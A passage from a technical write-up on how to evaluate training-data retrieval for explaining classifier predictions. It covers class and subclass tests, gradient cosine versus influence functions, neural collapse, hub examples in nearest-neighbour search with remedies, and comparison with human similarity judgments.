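| Raw input | 0.615 / 0.644 | 0.669 / 0.621 | 0.336 / 0.346 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.880 / 0.631 | 0.888 / 0.636 | 0.579 / 0.284 |
| All hidden layers | 0.848 / 0.691 | 0.871 / 0.738 | 0.630 / 0.488 |
| Gradient | – | 0.996 / 0.753 | 0.701 / 0.403 |
| Gradient with inverse curvature | – | 0.779 / 0.659 (relative influence function) | 0.372 / 0.309 (influence function) |
| Gradient with inverse Fisher matrix | – | – | 0.226 / 0.180 (Fisher kernel) |

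The cosine does better than the dot product in every row that has both, mainly because a few training examples with very long vectors rank as most similar in most dot-product comparisons. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine, which has the best average on both tests.

Yolcu and colleagues note that random retrieval passes either test with probability 1/C when there are C equally common original classes. This averages about 0.16 for the 13 models, so the Fisher kernel is barely better than chance. On CIFAR-10, the influence function scored 0.10 with a small convolutional network, which is chance level for ten classes.

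The subclass test also needs a stricter baseline. A measure that always found the right group, A or B, and then picked an example at random within it would pass with probability 2/C, however unequal the groups are. That probability averages about a third across the models. Neither the last-layer dot product nor the influence function reaches it. But these tests do not measure how well the influence function estimates influence.

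The averages also cover different sets of models. Those for hidden layers come from only the seven neural networks, because logistic regression has no hidden layers, while the gradient cosine's come from all 13 models. On the seven networks, the gradient cosine averages 0.72 on the subclass test, slightly below the all-layer cosine's 0.74. The difference is largest on CIFAR-10, where the all-layer cosine passed 71% of the time with MobileNetV2 and the gradient cosine 54%. Hanawa and colleagues rejected the all-layer cosine because on some datasets its scores for a trained network were too similar to those for a network with random weights. The gradient cosine's lead therefore depends on the class test and the comparison with random weights. For finding examples of the same subclass, the all-layer cosine was at least as good.

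The differences are easier to judge with a single example from AGNews. The model correctly classified a headline about Kerry's widening lead in California as world news. For this headline, the gradient cosine retrieved one about a poll that put Bush two points ahead of Kerry. The last-layer cosine retrieved one about a hurricane approaching Florida, labelled science and technology, and the influence function retrieved one about the death of a Greek judo athlete, labelled sport. The cosine of the raw inputs, which does not use the trained network, retrieved the same poll headline as the gradient cosine.

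In another case, the model classified a headline about people who could not take part in Google's stock market launch as science and technology. Last-layer cosine similarity retrieved a headline about hydrogen fuel research. The retrieved headline passes the class test because it has the same label, but few readers would accept it as a reason for the prediction.

Explanations often show several examples, so Hanawa and colleagues also required all of the top ten examples to pass. With the small CIFAR-10 network, the gradient cosine passed this stricter class test for 92% of inputs and the last-layer cosine for 33%. On the stricter subclass test, the gradient cosine passed for only 1%. If a developer shows ten images from such a model, some will probably look out of place with any of these measures.

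### Why the gradient cosine nearly always finds the right label

Hanawa and colleagues explain the gradient cosine's success with logistic regression, where the gradient has a simple form. This model is the last step of an ordinary neural classifier, applied directly to the input x. If it gives class c a probability of p_c, then for an item with label y the gradient for the weights of class c is

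(p_c − 1) x if c = y, and p_c x otherwise.

The numbers in front of x make up the residual r, which is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the item's label and 0 elsewhere. Every part of the gradient is thus an entry of r times x. The dot product of two such gradients is (r · r′)(x · x′), and dividing by the lengths gives

gradient cosine = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′).

The second factor is the cosine of the inputs. The first factor, cos(r, r′), depends on the labels, because the residual is negative or zero at the item's own label and positive or zero everywhere else. If two items have the same label, the signs of their residuals match in every position, so cos(r, r′) cannot be negative. If the labels differ, the signs are opposite at the positions of the two labels.

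Suppose a classifier has three labels, positive, negative and neutral, and gives an input probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It predicts "positive", so the residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The table compares this with the residuals of two training examples:

| Training label | Probabilities | Residual | cos(r, r′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.98 |
| negative | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | (0.2, −0.3, 0.1) | −0.79 |

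The negative example's score will be below zero as long as the cosine between the two inputs is positive, however similar they are.

With two labels, the residual of a positive item always has the form (−a, a) and that of a negative item (a, −a), so cos(r, r′) is 1 for equal labels and −1 for different ones. If the vectors have no negative entries, as with pixel values or word counts, the ordinary cosine is never negative. The top example must then have the predicted label, as long as at least one training example with that label has an ordinary cosine above zero with the input.

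The same formula holds for the last layer of a deep network, with the last hidden representation in place of x. It is only a guide for the full gradient, but Hanawa and colleagues found that the residuals also separated same-class from different-class pairs in the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

The gradient cosine's score is near-perfect partly because the measure uses the input's predicted label and the training example's label, and the class test checks whether those labels match. Logistic regression on CIFAR-10 classified only 35% of test images correctly, yet the gradient cosine's success rate on the class test rounded to 1.00. A developer could get the same result with any measure by searching only among training examples that have the predicted label.

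This also removes information that a user might want. Suppose the film-review data contained a negative sentence with the representation (6, 8), which points in the same direction as the input (3, 4). The ordinary cosine would be 1, so the user would see that the closest training sentence contradicts the positive prediction. The gradient cosine would be −1, so the user would instead see "Slow going, yet the cast is wonderful", which passes the test but gives less reason to doubt the prediction.

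The model's labels don't help in this way on the subclass test, because they distinguish only A from B. Hanawa and colleagues confirmed that the residuals alone scored at about chance on this test. The gradient cosine's score of 0.753 must therefore come from the rest of the gradient, so it is better evidence than the 0.996 that the measure is good.

### Hidden grammatical relations in a parser

Ouchi and colleagues applied the subclass test to their dependency parser, using existing relation labels, such as object and determiner, as the hidden subclasses. They trained the parser only to find each word's head, so the training data showed which edges were correct but not their relation labels. For each edge the parser found in a development text, they retrieved the most similar training edge and checked whether the two had the same label.

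The parser should, for example, match the edge between "wrote" and "novels" with the edge between "published" and "books", since both link a verb to its object. The percentages of edges that passed were:

| Last step in training | Similarity | Penn Treebank | UD-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights | dot product | 1.8 | 16.4 |
| weights | cosine | 67.5 | 51.5 |
| examples | dot product | 7.0 | 3.9 |
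| examples | cosine | 71.6 | 54.0 |

The Penn Treebank and UD-English are collections of English sentences with hand-checked grammatical analyses. All four parsers compare edges with training examples at prediction time. The choice between cosine and dot product made a difference of at least 35 points, while training for comparison added only 2.5 to 4.1 points to the cosine parsers' scores.

A perfect measure could not have scored 100, because Ouchi and colleagues counted every wrongly parsed edge as a failure. On the test texts, the cosine parser trained with examples found 96.4% of heads in the Penn Treebank and 91.0% in UD-English. If it was similarly accurate on the development texts, these figures are roughly the highest scores possible. On the same assumption, about 74% of the correctly parsed edges in the Penn Treebank and 59% of those in UD-English had a match with the right relation.

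The lower limit is harder to set, and Ouchi and colleagues give no chance score. Some relations are more common than others, so 1/C is too low. If a relation accounts for a share p of all edges, a randomly chosen training edge has that relation with probability p, and the chance score is the sum of p² over all relations. With three relations that account for 50%, 30% and 20% of edges, it would be 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, compared with 0.33 if they were equally common.

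A stronger baseline would match edges by their dependent word, without using a parser. It would often find the right relation because words such as "the" are nearly always determiners. Ouchi and colleagues' examples suggest that the parser benefits from such regularities. When an edge included a function word such as "if", the cosine parser tended to retrieve an edge with the same relation. When the head was a noun, it tended to retrieve another edge with a noun as its head, regardless of the relation. For example, it matched the possessive edge between "your" and "appeal" to the determiner edge between "The" and "food". Without a word-matching baseline, it is unclear how much of the 71.6% reflects grammar that the parser learned.

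### Objections to the subclass test

Hanawa and colleagues argue that an explanation should be plausible to any user, so the safe choice is a training example from the same subclass as the input. A frog may be a good reason for calling a cat an animal, but developers cannot count on every user to group things in the same way. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) similarly argues that users are unlikely to accept a similar case if they cannot understand why it counts as similar.

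The reply is convincing about plausibility. But if a network really does group cats and frogs together by their eyes, retrieving a frog for a cat image would reveal this, while retrieving another cat would hide it. The test gives a higher score to the measure that retrieves the cat, whether or not the network groups them this way.

A measure can even score higher on the subclass test by ignoring the network. On MNIST, distance between raw pixels passed the test for 93% of inputs, while distance between the convolutional network's last-layer representations passed for 89%. On the TREC questions, with a recurrent network, cosine similarity between raw inputs scored 0.82, about the same as the 0.81 for cosine similarity between gradients. A high score therefore means little unless a separate test shows that the measure depends on the model.

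Another difficulty is that the frog belongs to a natural group, animals, whereas the experiments used random groups. Hanawa and colleagues chose random groups so that no measure would gain from fitting a particular taxonomy. This makes the comparison between measures fair, but it probably also makes the test easier than real use. A network that must put aeroplanes and dogs in one class has to learn unrelated features for each, and these features keep the two apart inside the network.

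Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, compared the two kinds of grouping on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs whose 100 classes are officially grouped into 20 superclasses of five. They trained one network on the official superclasses and another on 20 random ones, then plotted the last-layer representations. The original classes were much better separated in the random groups. In the official group of land vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together, though both were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed. A measure that passes the test with random groups may therefore still fail to separate closely related kinds within a natural class. The parser's relations are a better test in this respect because they come from grammar.

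### Whether a network keeps subclasses apart

The subclass test also works only if the network distinguishes between subclasses. If it represents all animals alike, no faithful measure can pass except by luck. Hanawa and colleagues checked this by plotting the representations from all hidden layers in two dimensions. They saw fairly clear clusters for MNIST and TREC but only vague ones for CIFAR-10 and AGNews. The plots are weak evidence that the network separates subclasses, especially for measures that use only the last layer, because they include earlier layers that may keep details the last one loses.

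One reason to expect such a loss is neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. It occurs when training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly. The last-layer representations of examples with the same label draw together, so the spread within classes approaches zero relative to the spread between classes. The class averages settle at equal distances from one another.

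If the collapse were complete, all training examples with the same label would have the same last-layer representation. They would all be equally similar to a new input, so the choice of a nearest neighbour among them would be arbitrary. A last-layer search could then pass the class test perfectly without explaining anything beyond the label.

Yang and colleagues tested whether neural collapse removes all differences between the representations of examples with the same label. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as aeroplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. The usual measurements confirmed neural collapse, with one tight cluster for each merged label. They then calculated the average squared distance between the representations of every two original classes. At the end of training, the representations of aeroplanes were still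 closer on average to one another than to those of dogs, which had the same label.

To find out how much of the original labelling remained, they followed three steps:

1. Reduce the representations in each merged class to two dimensions and let a clustering algorithm split them into two clusters, without using the original labels.
2. Treat the ten resulting clusters as ten labels and train a linear classifier on the network's representations to predict them.
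3. Match the clusters to the original classes in the way that gives the best result, and measure accuracy on the original ten-class test set.

The accuracy was above 93%, close to that of the same network trained on all ten labels. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data. Midway through training, the representations already formed ten clusters matching the original classes, and these later drew together into five.

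After an apparent collapse, a last-layer search can still rank examples of the same class by the differences that remain, though these may be tiny. A display of similarity scores might show 0.999 for every example of the right class. Yang and colleagues found this finer structure in the ResNet and DenseNet families of image networks but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the training settings.

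A similarity measure may not use information even when it is present. A linear classifier can learn to give a large weight to a small difference between aeroplanes and dogs, but the cosine weights all directions equally. This may partly explain why the last-layer cosine passed the subclass test only 32% of the time with MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, although that experiment also had fewer training images and larger groups. The same cosine passed the class test nearly every time. Adding the earlier layers raised the subclass figure to 71%, so a developer who wants examples of the right subclass has good reason to include them.

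### Later uses of the tests

Researchers in training-data attribution have since adopted both tests. Their methods score how much each training example contributed to an output, and the direct way to check the scores is to retrain the model on different subsets of the data. In *quanda*, Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) point out that retraining takes a lot of compute and that its results vary randomly from run to run, which can hide the effect of changing the data. They also found that results from separate studies are often not comparable, because each group made its own assumptions and implementation choices. They built a software toolkit, also named quanda, with standard versions of the tests.

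Quanda's documentation lists ready-made versions of both tests for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of animal photographs. For text, it lists only the class test, with BERT on a question-answering dataset. It puts the two tests under "downstream task evaluator", separate from its ground-truth measure, which relies on retraining. Hanawa and colleagues proposed the tests as minimal requirements, so failing either one would rule a measure out. Developers using a toolkit that compares methods by score may be tempted to treat a high score as proof of quality. *DualView* guards against this by combining the two tests with others, such as whether a method can find training examples with deliberately wrong labels.

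*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the class test to language models fine-tuned on instructions and responses. These models have no class labels, so the paper uses other properties of the training data. The retrieved example must match the test item's task in FLAN (a collection of 66 language tasks), its source dataset in Tulu (which has 12), or its safety label in SafeRLHF (safe or unsafe). The models generate text and do not predict these properties, so the test is closer to the original subclass test than to the class test.

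The paper compares three methods. GTE-Small is a general text-embedding model, which turns texts into vectors without access to the language model under study. LoGra is an efficient version of the influence function that shortens gradients to a chosen length. AirRep, the paper's own method, starts from GTE-Small and adjusts its vectors to predict the effects of retraining.

Because they also measured those effects directly, their results show how far the class test can stand in for retraining. They fine-tuned a small language model on 100 random subsets of the data and recorded its loss on each test item. They then calculated the rank correlation between the real losses and each method's predictions, so that 100 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relationship. The table gives the percentage that passed the class test before the slash and this retraining score after it:

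| Method | Numbers per example | FLAN | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small | 384 | 50.6 / 0.9 | 76.6 / 1.1 | 90.6 / 26.8 |
| LoGra, short | 1,152 | 71.6 / 13.3 | 76.6 / 10.2 | 78.0 / 24.8 |
| LoGra, long | 18,432 | 85.4 / 19.8 | 86.0 / 14.9 | 83.2 / 26.8 |
| AirRep | 384 | 86.4 / 21.1 | 88.2 / 15.1 | 87.2 / 46.1 |

On FLAN, the two scores rank the methods in the same order. On Tulu, GTE-Small and the shorter version of LoGra have the same class-test score, but GTE-Small predicts the retraining effects very poorly. On SafeRLHF, GTE-Small has the best class-test score and AirRep has by far the best retraining score. Sun and colleagues think AirRep did worse on the safety labels because its training data contained no harmful text. A general text-embedding model can evidently recognise that two texts are both harmful without any information about how the language model learned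 from them.

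## Finding and removing examples that are retrieved for almost every input

A hub is a training example that appears among the nearest neighbours of very many inputs. To find hubs, researchers count how many inputs have each training example x among their k nearest neighbours. This count is the k-occurrence of x, written N_k(x).

Ouchi and colleagues made this count for their dependency parsers with k = 10. The inputs were the 25,148 edges of an English development text, and the neighbours came from 204,585 training edges. The lists therefore had 251,480 places, so a training edge should appear about 1.2 times on average. The table shows the edge that appeared most often with each of the four parsers from the subclass test:

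| Last step in training | Similarity | Most frequent training edge | N₁₀ | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights | dot product | ROOT – find | 19,407 | 77% |
| weights | cosine | help – time | 82 | 0.3% |
| examples | dot product | said – airlifted | 22,493 | 89% |
| examples | cosine | force – Israel | 34 | 0.1% |

ROOT is an artificial word that serves as the head of a sentence's main word. The edge in the first row comes from a sentence that begins "Please find". The parser retrieved it for the edge between "Jennifer" and "Anderson" in "Jennifer M. Anderson" and for the edge between "after" and "all" in "after all". The "Please find" example doesn't help explain why the parser linked two parts of a name.

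An explanation that includes hubs can still accurately reflect how the parser computes its scores. In a dot-product parser, the ten training edges with the largest dot products also make the ten largest contributions to a head's score. A hub doesn't reduce accuracy if it adds more to the correct head's score than to the other candidates' scores. But if it does this for nearly every word in a text, it doesn't explain anything about a particular word.

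### Long vectors

Hanawa and colleagues give a condition under which the dot product ranks a wrong example above the right one. Let q be the vector of the input, r that of the right example and w that of the wrong one. The dot product of q and r is |q| |r| cos(q, r), which is never more than |q| |r|. The dot product of q and w is |q| |w| cos(q, w). Dividing both by |q| shows that the wrong example ranks higher whenever

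|r| < |w| cos(q, w).

This condition does not depend on the direction of r, so even a right example that points in exactly the same direction as the input will rank below a wrong one that is long enough.

Take the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and three training examples:

| Training example | Length | Dot product with (1, 0) | Cosine with (1, 0) | Dot product with (0, 1) | Cosine with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
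| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.91 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| (2, 10) | 10.20 | 2 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.98 |

Suppose the training examples are (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (2, 10). For the input (1, 0), the right example is (0.9, 0.1), with a dot product of 0.9. But (2, 10) has a dot product of 2, so it ranks first, although it points in a very different direction. For the input (0, 1), (2, 10) ranks first again. It is a fairly good match this time, but (0.1, 0.9) has a slightly higher cosine and less than a tenth of the dot product. Because (2, 10) is about 11 times as long as the other two examples, it ranks first for any input within about 85 degrees of its own direction, which covers nearly half of all directions in a plane.

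Hanawa and colleagues found this pattern in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Only a few training images had very long vectors under the influence function, the Fisher kernel and the dot product of gradients, but these measures selected only from those few images, whatever the class of the input. The evidence from the parsers is less direct. Ouchi and colleagues call vector length only a likely cause, and they trained each parser separately, so the counts do not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

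### Central positions in high-dimensional data

Hubs also form when length plays no part. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, generated 10,000 random points, drew each coordinate independently from a normal distribution, and found the five nearest neighbours of every point by straight-line distance. They summarised the counts by their skewness,

S = average of ((N_k(x) − μ) / σ)³,

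where μ is the mean of the counts and σ their standard deviation. Skewness is 0 if the counts are symmetric around the mean, and large if a few points have very high counts. It was 0.1 with three coordinates per point, 2.1 with 20 and 19.2 with 100.

The hubs were the points nearest the mean of the data. With three coordinates, the number of times a point was retrieved had almost no correlation with its distance from the mean (−0.05). With 20 and 100 coordinates, the correlation was about −0.9.

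The reason lies in the squared distance between an input q and a training example t, which is |q|² + |t|² − 2 q · t. The term |q|² is the same for every training example. If the mean is at the origin, |t|² is smaller for examples near the mean, which brings them closer to every input. Only the last term depends on how well the two vectors match. With three coordinates, 10,000 points fill the space so densely that almost any input has a point very close to it, so the match determines which example is nearest. With 100 coordinates, the points are too sparse for close matches, so examples near the mean have a real advantage.

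Shigeto, Shimbo and Matsumoto (2018), in *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification*, restate a formula for the size of this advantage. If the squared lengths of two training examples differ by γ standard deviations, their average squared distances from an input differ by

γ s² √(2d),

where s² is the variance of each coordinate and d is the number of coordinates. For d = 100, s² = 1 and γ = 2, this comes to 28. For a typical input, the match term 2 q · t has a standard deviation of about 20 across training examples, so an average example needs an unusually good match to make up the difference.

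Dividing every vector by its length makes |t|² equal to 1 for all examples and removes this advantage. In the experiment of Radovanović and colleagues, cosine similarity produced no hubs in the normally distributed data, whose points spread evenly in all directions around the origin. Real representations are rarely spread so evenly. The average cosine between a training example and the inputs is t · m, where t is the example scaled to length 1 and m is the average of the inputs after each is scaled to length 1. Unless m is zero, the training examples that point most nearly in the direction of m have the highest average cosine with the inputs.

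Radovanović and colleagues measured the skewness of N₁₀ on six collections of texts, represented by word counts and compared by cosine. It ranged from 1.2 to 8.8 and was highest for film reviews. The parsers' counts also suggest that normalising reduces hubs without removing them. The most frequent edges under the cosine appeared 82 and 34 times, which is still 67 and 28 times as often as the average edge. However, few users would notice an example that turns up for one input in 300.

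In most real data, hubs lie closer to the centre of their own cluster than to the centre of the whole data set. If a film-review classifier groups positive sentences into one cluster, the sentence nearest that cluster's centre may become a hub for positive inputs. The identical class test would not detect this hub, because its label would match the prediction.

Intrinsic dimension is a better guide to how serious the problem will be than the number of coordinates. It is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data without losing information. Across 50 data sets, skewness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with intrinsic dimension and 0.62 with the number of coordinates. A sentence representation with hundreds of coordinates may have a much lower intrinsic dimension, so its hubs may be milder than those of random vectors of the same size.

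### How to check for hubs

A developer can check a retrieval system in five steps:

1. Retrieve the k nearest training examples for several thousand inputs that were not used in training.
2. Count N_k(x) for every training example, including those with a count of zero.
3. Divide the highest count by the number of inputs.
4. Calculate the skewness of the counts.
5. Calculate the share of training examples that never appear.

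No single figure fully describes how unevenly training examples are retrieved. Suppose there are ten training examples, ten inputs and k = 1. If one example is retrieved for all ten inputs, the counts have a skewness of 2.7. If five examples are retrieved twice each, the skewness is 0, even though the other five are never retrieved. When k = 1, the highest possible skewness also grows roughly with the square root of the number of training examples, so values from data sets of different sizes are not directly comparable.

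The share of examples that never appear also needs a baseline. With the parser's 251,480 places and 204,585 training edges, random retrieval would leave out about 29% of the edges. Only a share well above this would point to a problem. Researchers in music recommendation call songs that never appear in any list "orphans" (Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues, 2012, *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*). An orphan may be the best explanation for some input, but the user never sees it because hubs take up the places.

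*scikit-hubness* (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer, 2019) is free software for these checks. It computes the skewness and the Robin Hood index, which is the share of all places that would have to move from popular to unpopular examples to make the counts equal. In the case of ten examples with one hub, the index is 0.9. The developer should then read the top few hubs alongside some of the inputs that retrieved them, because the figures don't show whether the matches make sense.

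### Remedies that change the vectors

The remedy that needs the least computation is to divide every training vector by its length once and store the results. Dividing the input's vector by its length as well turns the dot product into the cosine but does not change the ranking. This remedy discards length, which may carry information. In an ordinary classifier, doubling the length of a representation doubles the differences between the label scores and so makes the prediction more confident.

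Centring subtracts the mean of the training vectors, c, from every vector. For the dot product, this gives

(q − c) · (t − c) = q · t − c · t + a constant that depends only on q.

Each training example's score thus falls by c · t, and it falls most for the examples most similar to the average. For example, the training vectors (10, 3), (10, 0) and (10, −3) have mean (10, 0). By cosine similarity, (10, 0) is the nearest neighbour of both the inputs (10, 1) and (10, −1). After centring, the training vectors become (0, 3), (0, 0) and (0, −3), and the inputs become (0, 1) and (0, −1). The dot product then retrieves (10, 3) for the first input and (10, −3) for the second.

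Whether centring is an improvement depends on what the user wants to know. The vector (10, 0) is closer to both inputs in straight-line distance, and centring does not change that distance because it shifts all the vectors equally. After centring, however, vectors count as similar when they differ from the average in the same way. Calculating and subtracting the mean takes one pass through the stored vectors.

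Shigeto and colleagues move only the labelled examples, not the inputs. They pair each labelled example with a near neighbour of the same class and use ridge regression to find a matrix that, on average, moves the neighbour towards the example. Ridge regression also shrinks the spread of the moved examples, and the smaller s² reduces the advantage γ s² √(2d) of central examples. Moving the inputs instead encourages hubs. The calculation has an exact solution and often ran more than a hundred times faster than the distance-learning methods they compared it with. However, it uses class labels, so it changes which examples count as similar as well as how often each one is retrieved.

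Hanawa and colleagues also tried normalised versions of the gradient measures: the gradient cosine, the relative influence function and a cosine version of the Fisher kernel. On CIFAR-10 with the small convolutional network, normalising raised the Fisher kernel's class-test score from 0.20 to 0.93. The influence function's score rose only from 0.10 to 0.12, so long vectors were evidently not its only problem.

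Normalising the influence function also adds computation. The plain version needs one slow multiplication by the inverse curvature matrix for each input, followed by a dot product of the result with every training gradient. Finding the lengths needed for normalising requires the same multiplication for every training example.

### Remedies that rescale the distances

A hub is close to many inputs, but most of them are not especially close to it compared with its other neighbours. Local scaling uses this asymmetry. The version that Schnitzer and colleagues tested replaces the distance d(x, y) with

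d(x, y) / √(μ(x) μ(y)),

where μ(x) is the average distance from x to its own k nearest neighbours. Suppose an input has a hub at distance 4 and an ordinary example at distance 5, so that its own average for k = 2 is 4.5. The hub's neighbours are close, with an average distance of 2, and those of the ordinary example are at 4.5. The hub's scaled distance is 4 / √(4.5 × 2) = 1.33, and that of the ordinary example is 5 / 4.5 = 1.11. The ordinary example is now the nearer of the two.

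Mutual proximity makes the same comparison with all the data rather than the nearest few items. For an input x and a training example y, the calculation is:

1. Find the items that are farther from x than y is.
2. Find the items that are farther from y than x is.
3. Count the items that are in both groups and divide by the number of items.

A faster version multiplies the shares from the first two steps instead of counting the overlap. Suppose there are 100 items and the hub is the input's nearest neighbour, so 98 items are farther from the input than the hub is. If only 40 items are farther from the hub than the input is, the hub's mutual proximity is 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.39. An ordinary example with shares of 0.97 and 0.95 gets 0.92 and ranks higher.

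Schnitzer and colleagues tested both methods on 30 data sets. The average skewness of N₅ fell from 2.5 to 0.94 with local scaling and to 0.29 with mutual proximity. On four text collections compared by cosine, the skewness and the accuracy of a vote among five neighbours were:

| Collection | Skewness: cosine / local scaling / mutual proximity | Accuracy in %: cosine / local scaling / mutual proximity |
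|---|---|---|
| Tweets about music artists, 17 classes | 14.63 / 2.94 / 1.79 | 26.6 / 53.0 / 50.8 |
| Newsgroup posts, 20 classes | 5.14 / 1.32 / 0.60 | 65.6 / 68.5 / 68.4 |
| Dexter, 2 classes | 4.22 / 2.02 / 0.58 | 80.3 / 86.0 / 90.0 |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 4.07 / 1.22 / 0.36 | 75.7 / 76.0 / 76.7 |

The tweets show how much hubs can harm a vote. With the film reviews, mutual proximity removed most of the skewness but barely changed the accuracy, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss a serious problem with the explanations, as with the parser. The texts in these collections are represented as word counts, and results may differ for representations from a neural network.

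Both methods need much more preparation than normalising. Local scaling requires the nearest neighbours of every training example. Exact mutual proximity requires the distance between every two items, which for the parser's training edges means about 21 billion distances, or 84 gigabytes at four bytes each. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore estimate the mean and standard deviation of each item's distances from a random sample, and found that 30 items are enough if the distances follow a normal distribution. This reduces the number of distances to about six million. The software by Feldbauer and colleagues offers exact and approximate versions of both methods.

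### Changing the display or the prediction

The network does not use post-hoc neighbours to make its prediction, so a developer can apply any of these remedies without breaking a link between the two. The developer still has to state which measure the explanation uses.

In a model that predicts by comparison, applying a remedy only to the display breaks the link between the examples shown and the prediction. Suppose a dot-product parser has an input edge (1, 0) and the training edges (0.9, 0.1) and (2, 10). A display that ranks the training edges by cosine would put the first on top, although it adds only 0.9 to the score and the second adds 2. The user would see a sensible example but miss the one that contributed more.

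Developers can instead build the remedy into the model by training and using the parser with the cosine. This parser is almost as accurate as the one with the dot product, and the examples it displays are again those that contribute most to the score. It also keeps the fast mode. Developers have to make the change before training, since the parser loses much of its accuracy if they switch to the cosine afterwards.

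Centring cannot be used in the dot-product parser's search for heads, because training edges centred on their mean add up to zero, so every candidate head would score zero. Local scaling and mutual proximity would work in a vote among neighbours, such as the one in a wrapper box, but not in the parser's fast mode. The rescaled similarities are no longer dot products that a program can add up in advance, and each new input must also be compared with the stored distances.

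### Class outliers

With gradient-based methods, the training examples that keep reappearing tend to be ones the model fits badly, because the length of a gradient depends on the length of the residual. If a classifier gives a sentence's correct label a probability of 0.8 and two other labels 0.1 each, the residual has a length of 0.24. If it gives another sentence's correct label only 0.05 and a wrong label 0.9, the length is 1.31. The second sentence's gradient in the last layer is therefore more than five times as long, assuming that the two representations have the same length.

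*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) defines class outliers as training examples with a high loss, many of which are ambiguous even to people. In a classifier of dog and fish photographs, the images that three attribution methods retrieved most often were usually class outliers. The three methods were influence functions; TraceIn, which adds up dot products of gradients over the course of training; and datamodels, which estimate each example's effect by training many models on different subsets. The relative influence function mostly avoided class outliers.

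Nematov and colleagues then tested whether avoiding outliers improves explanations. They measured relevance as the average cosine similarity between an image and its retrieved examples, using vectors from a pre-trained network. They measured overlap as the number of examples that two randomly chosen explanations have in common, divided by the number of different examples in the two combined.

To measure correctness, they planted rules in a collection of text messages, such as labelling every French message as spam. After checking that the model had learned each rule, they explained its predictions for messages to which the rule applied. Correctness is the share of retrieved messages to which the rule also applies, whether or not their labels follow it. With five examples per explanation, the results were:

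| Method | Relevance | Overlap | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Datamodels | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Relative influence | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Relative influence retrieved more similar and more varied examples, but missed most of the messages that showed the rule. Nematov and colleagues explain that inconsistent labelling gave these messages a high loss, especially the few whose labels broke the rule, so the method treated them as outliers and suppressed them.

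A weakness of the relevance score is that a plain nearest-neighbour search in the pre-trained network's vectors would get the best possible result without using the classifier. The correctness result is harder to dismiss. An ambiguous training example may be a poor explanation for most inputs but the right one for an input that is ambiguous in the same way. A developer who removes every frequently retrieved example from the display would lose it even for the inputs it explains well.

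### Hubs that belong in the list

Some examples should be retrieved often. If a label has only three training examples and hundreds of inputs, those three will have high counts under any sensible measure. A short, typical sentence such as "A great film" may also be a reasonable match for many short, favourable reviews.

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) make a similar argument about language models in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*. These models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) by comparing the vector of the text so far with a vector for every token in their vocabulary. The researchers tested five models with about seven billion parameters each, including Llama 3 and Mistral, on 50,000 text fragments from each of three collections. They counted the ten most probable next tokens as each fragment's nearest neighbours.

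The skewness of the counts was above 40 for every model and collection, and at least one token always appeared in more than 10,000 lists. But the hubs were tokens such as "the", "and", the comma and the line break, which very often do come next, so removing them would make the predictions worse. In one collection, the model Pythia was right 39% of the time when it gave its highest probability to a hub, compared with 28% for other tokens. The hubs also varied with the kind of text. Their counts in that collection had a rank correlation of 0.71 with token frequencies there, but only 0.25 with frequencies in a collection of books.

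The neighbours in that comparison are tokens, however, not training texts. Nielsen and colleagues also compared the fragments with one another, using the models' last-layer vectors, which is much closer to a search for similar training examples. Using straight-line distance, they again found high skewness, but now the hubs were neighbours of fragments with quite different meanings. Scaling the vectors to length 1, which ranks neighbours as cosine similarity does, did not solve the problem in general. They recommend that anyone comparing texts by such vectors also use a method that reduces hubs.

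## Checking whether the model's similarity matches people's

Removing hubs makes the retrieved examples vary from one input to the next, but they can still look unrelated to the input. For example, a classifier of butterflies and moths may label nearly every photograph correctly and still retrieve training images that people find quite unlike the input.

### Why accurate classifiers find odd neighbours

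The usual training loss depends on a representation only through the label scores. If a classifier has two labels and a 512-number representation, its probabilities depend only on the representation's position along one direction, given by the difference between the labels' weight vectors. Two butterfly photographs at the same position along that direction have the same loss, however far apart they are in the other 511 dimensions. The loss includes no measure of how alike people find two photographs, yet a search by distance counts all 512 dimensions equally.

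*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) measured the mismatch between image models' similarity judgments and people's. The study asked 473 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three images. An image model does this by finding the two images with the most similar representations and picking the third. On sets that tested the boundary between two classes, the best classifier agreed with the majority of people 93.7% of the time, compared with 89.2% for an individual person.

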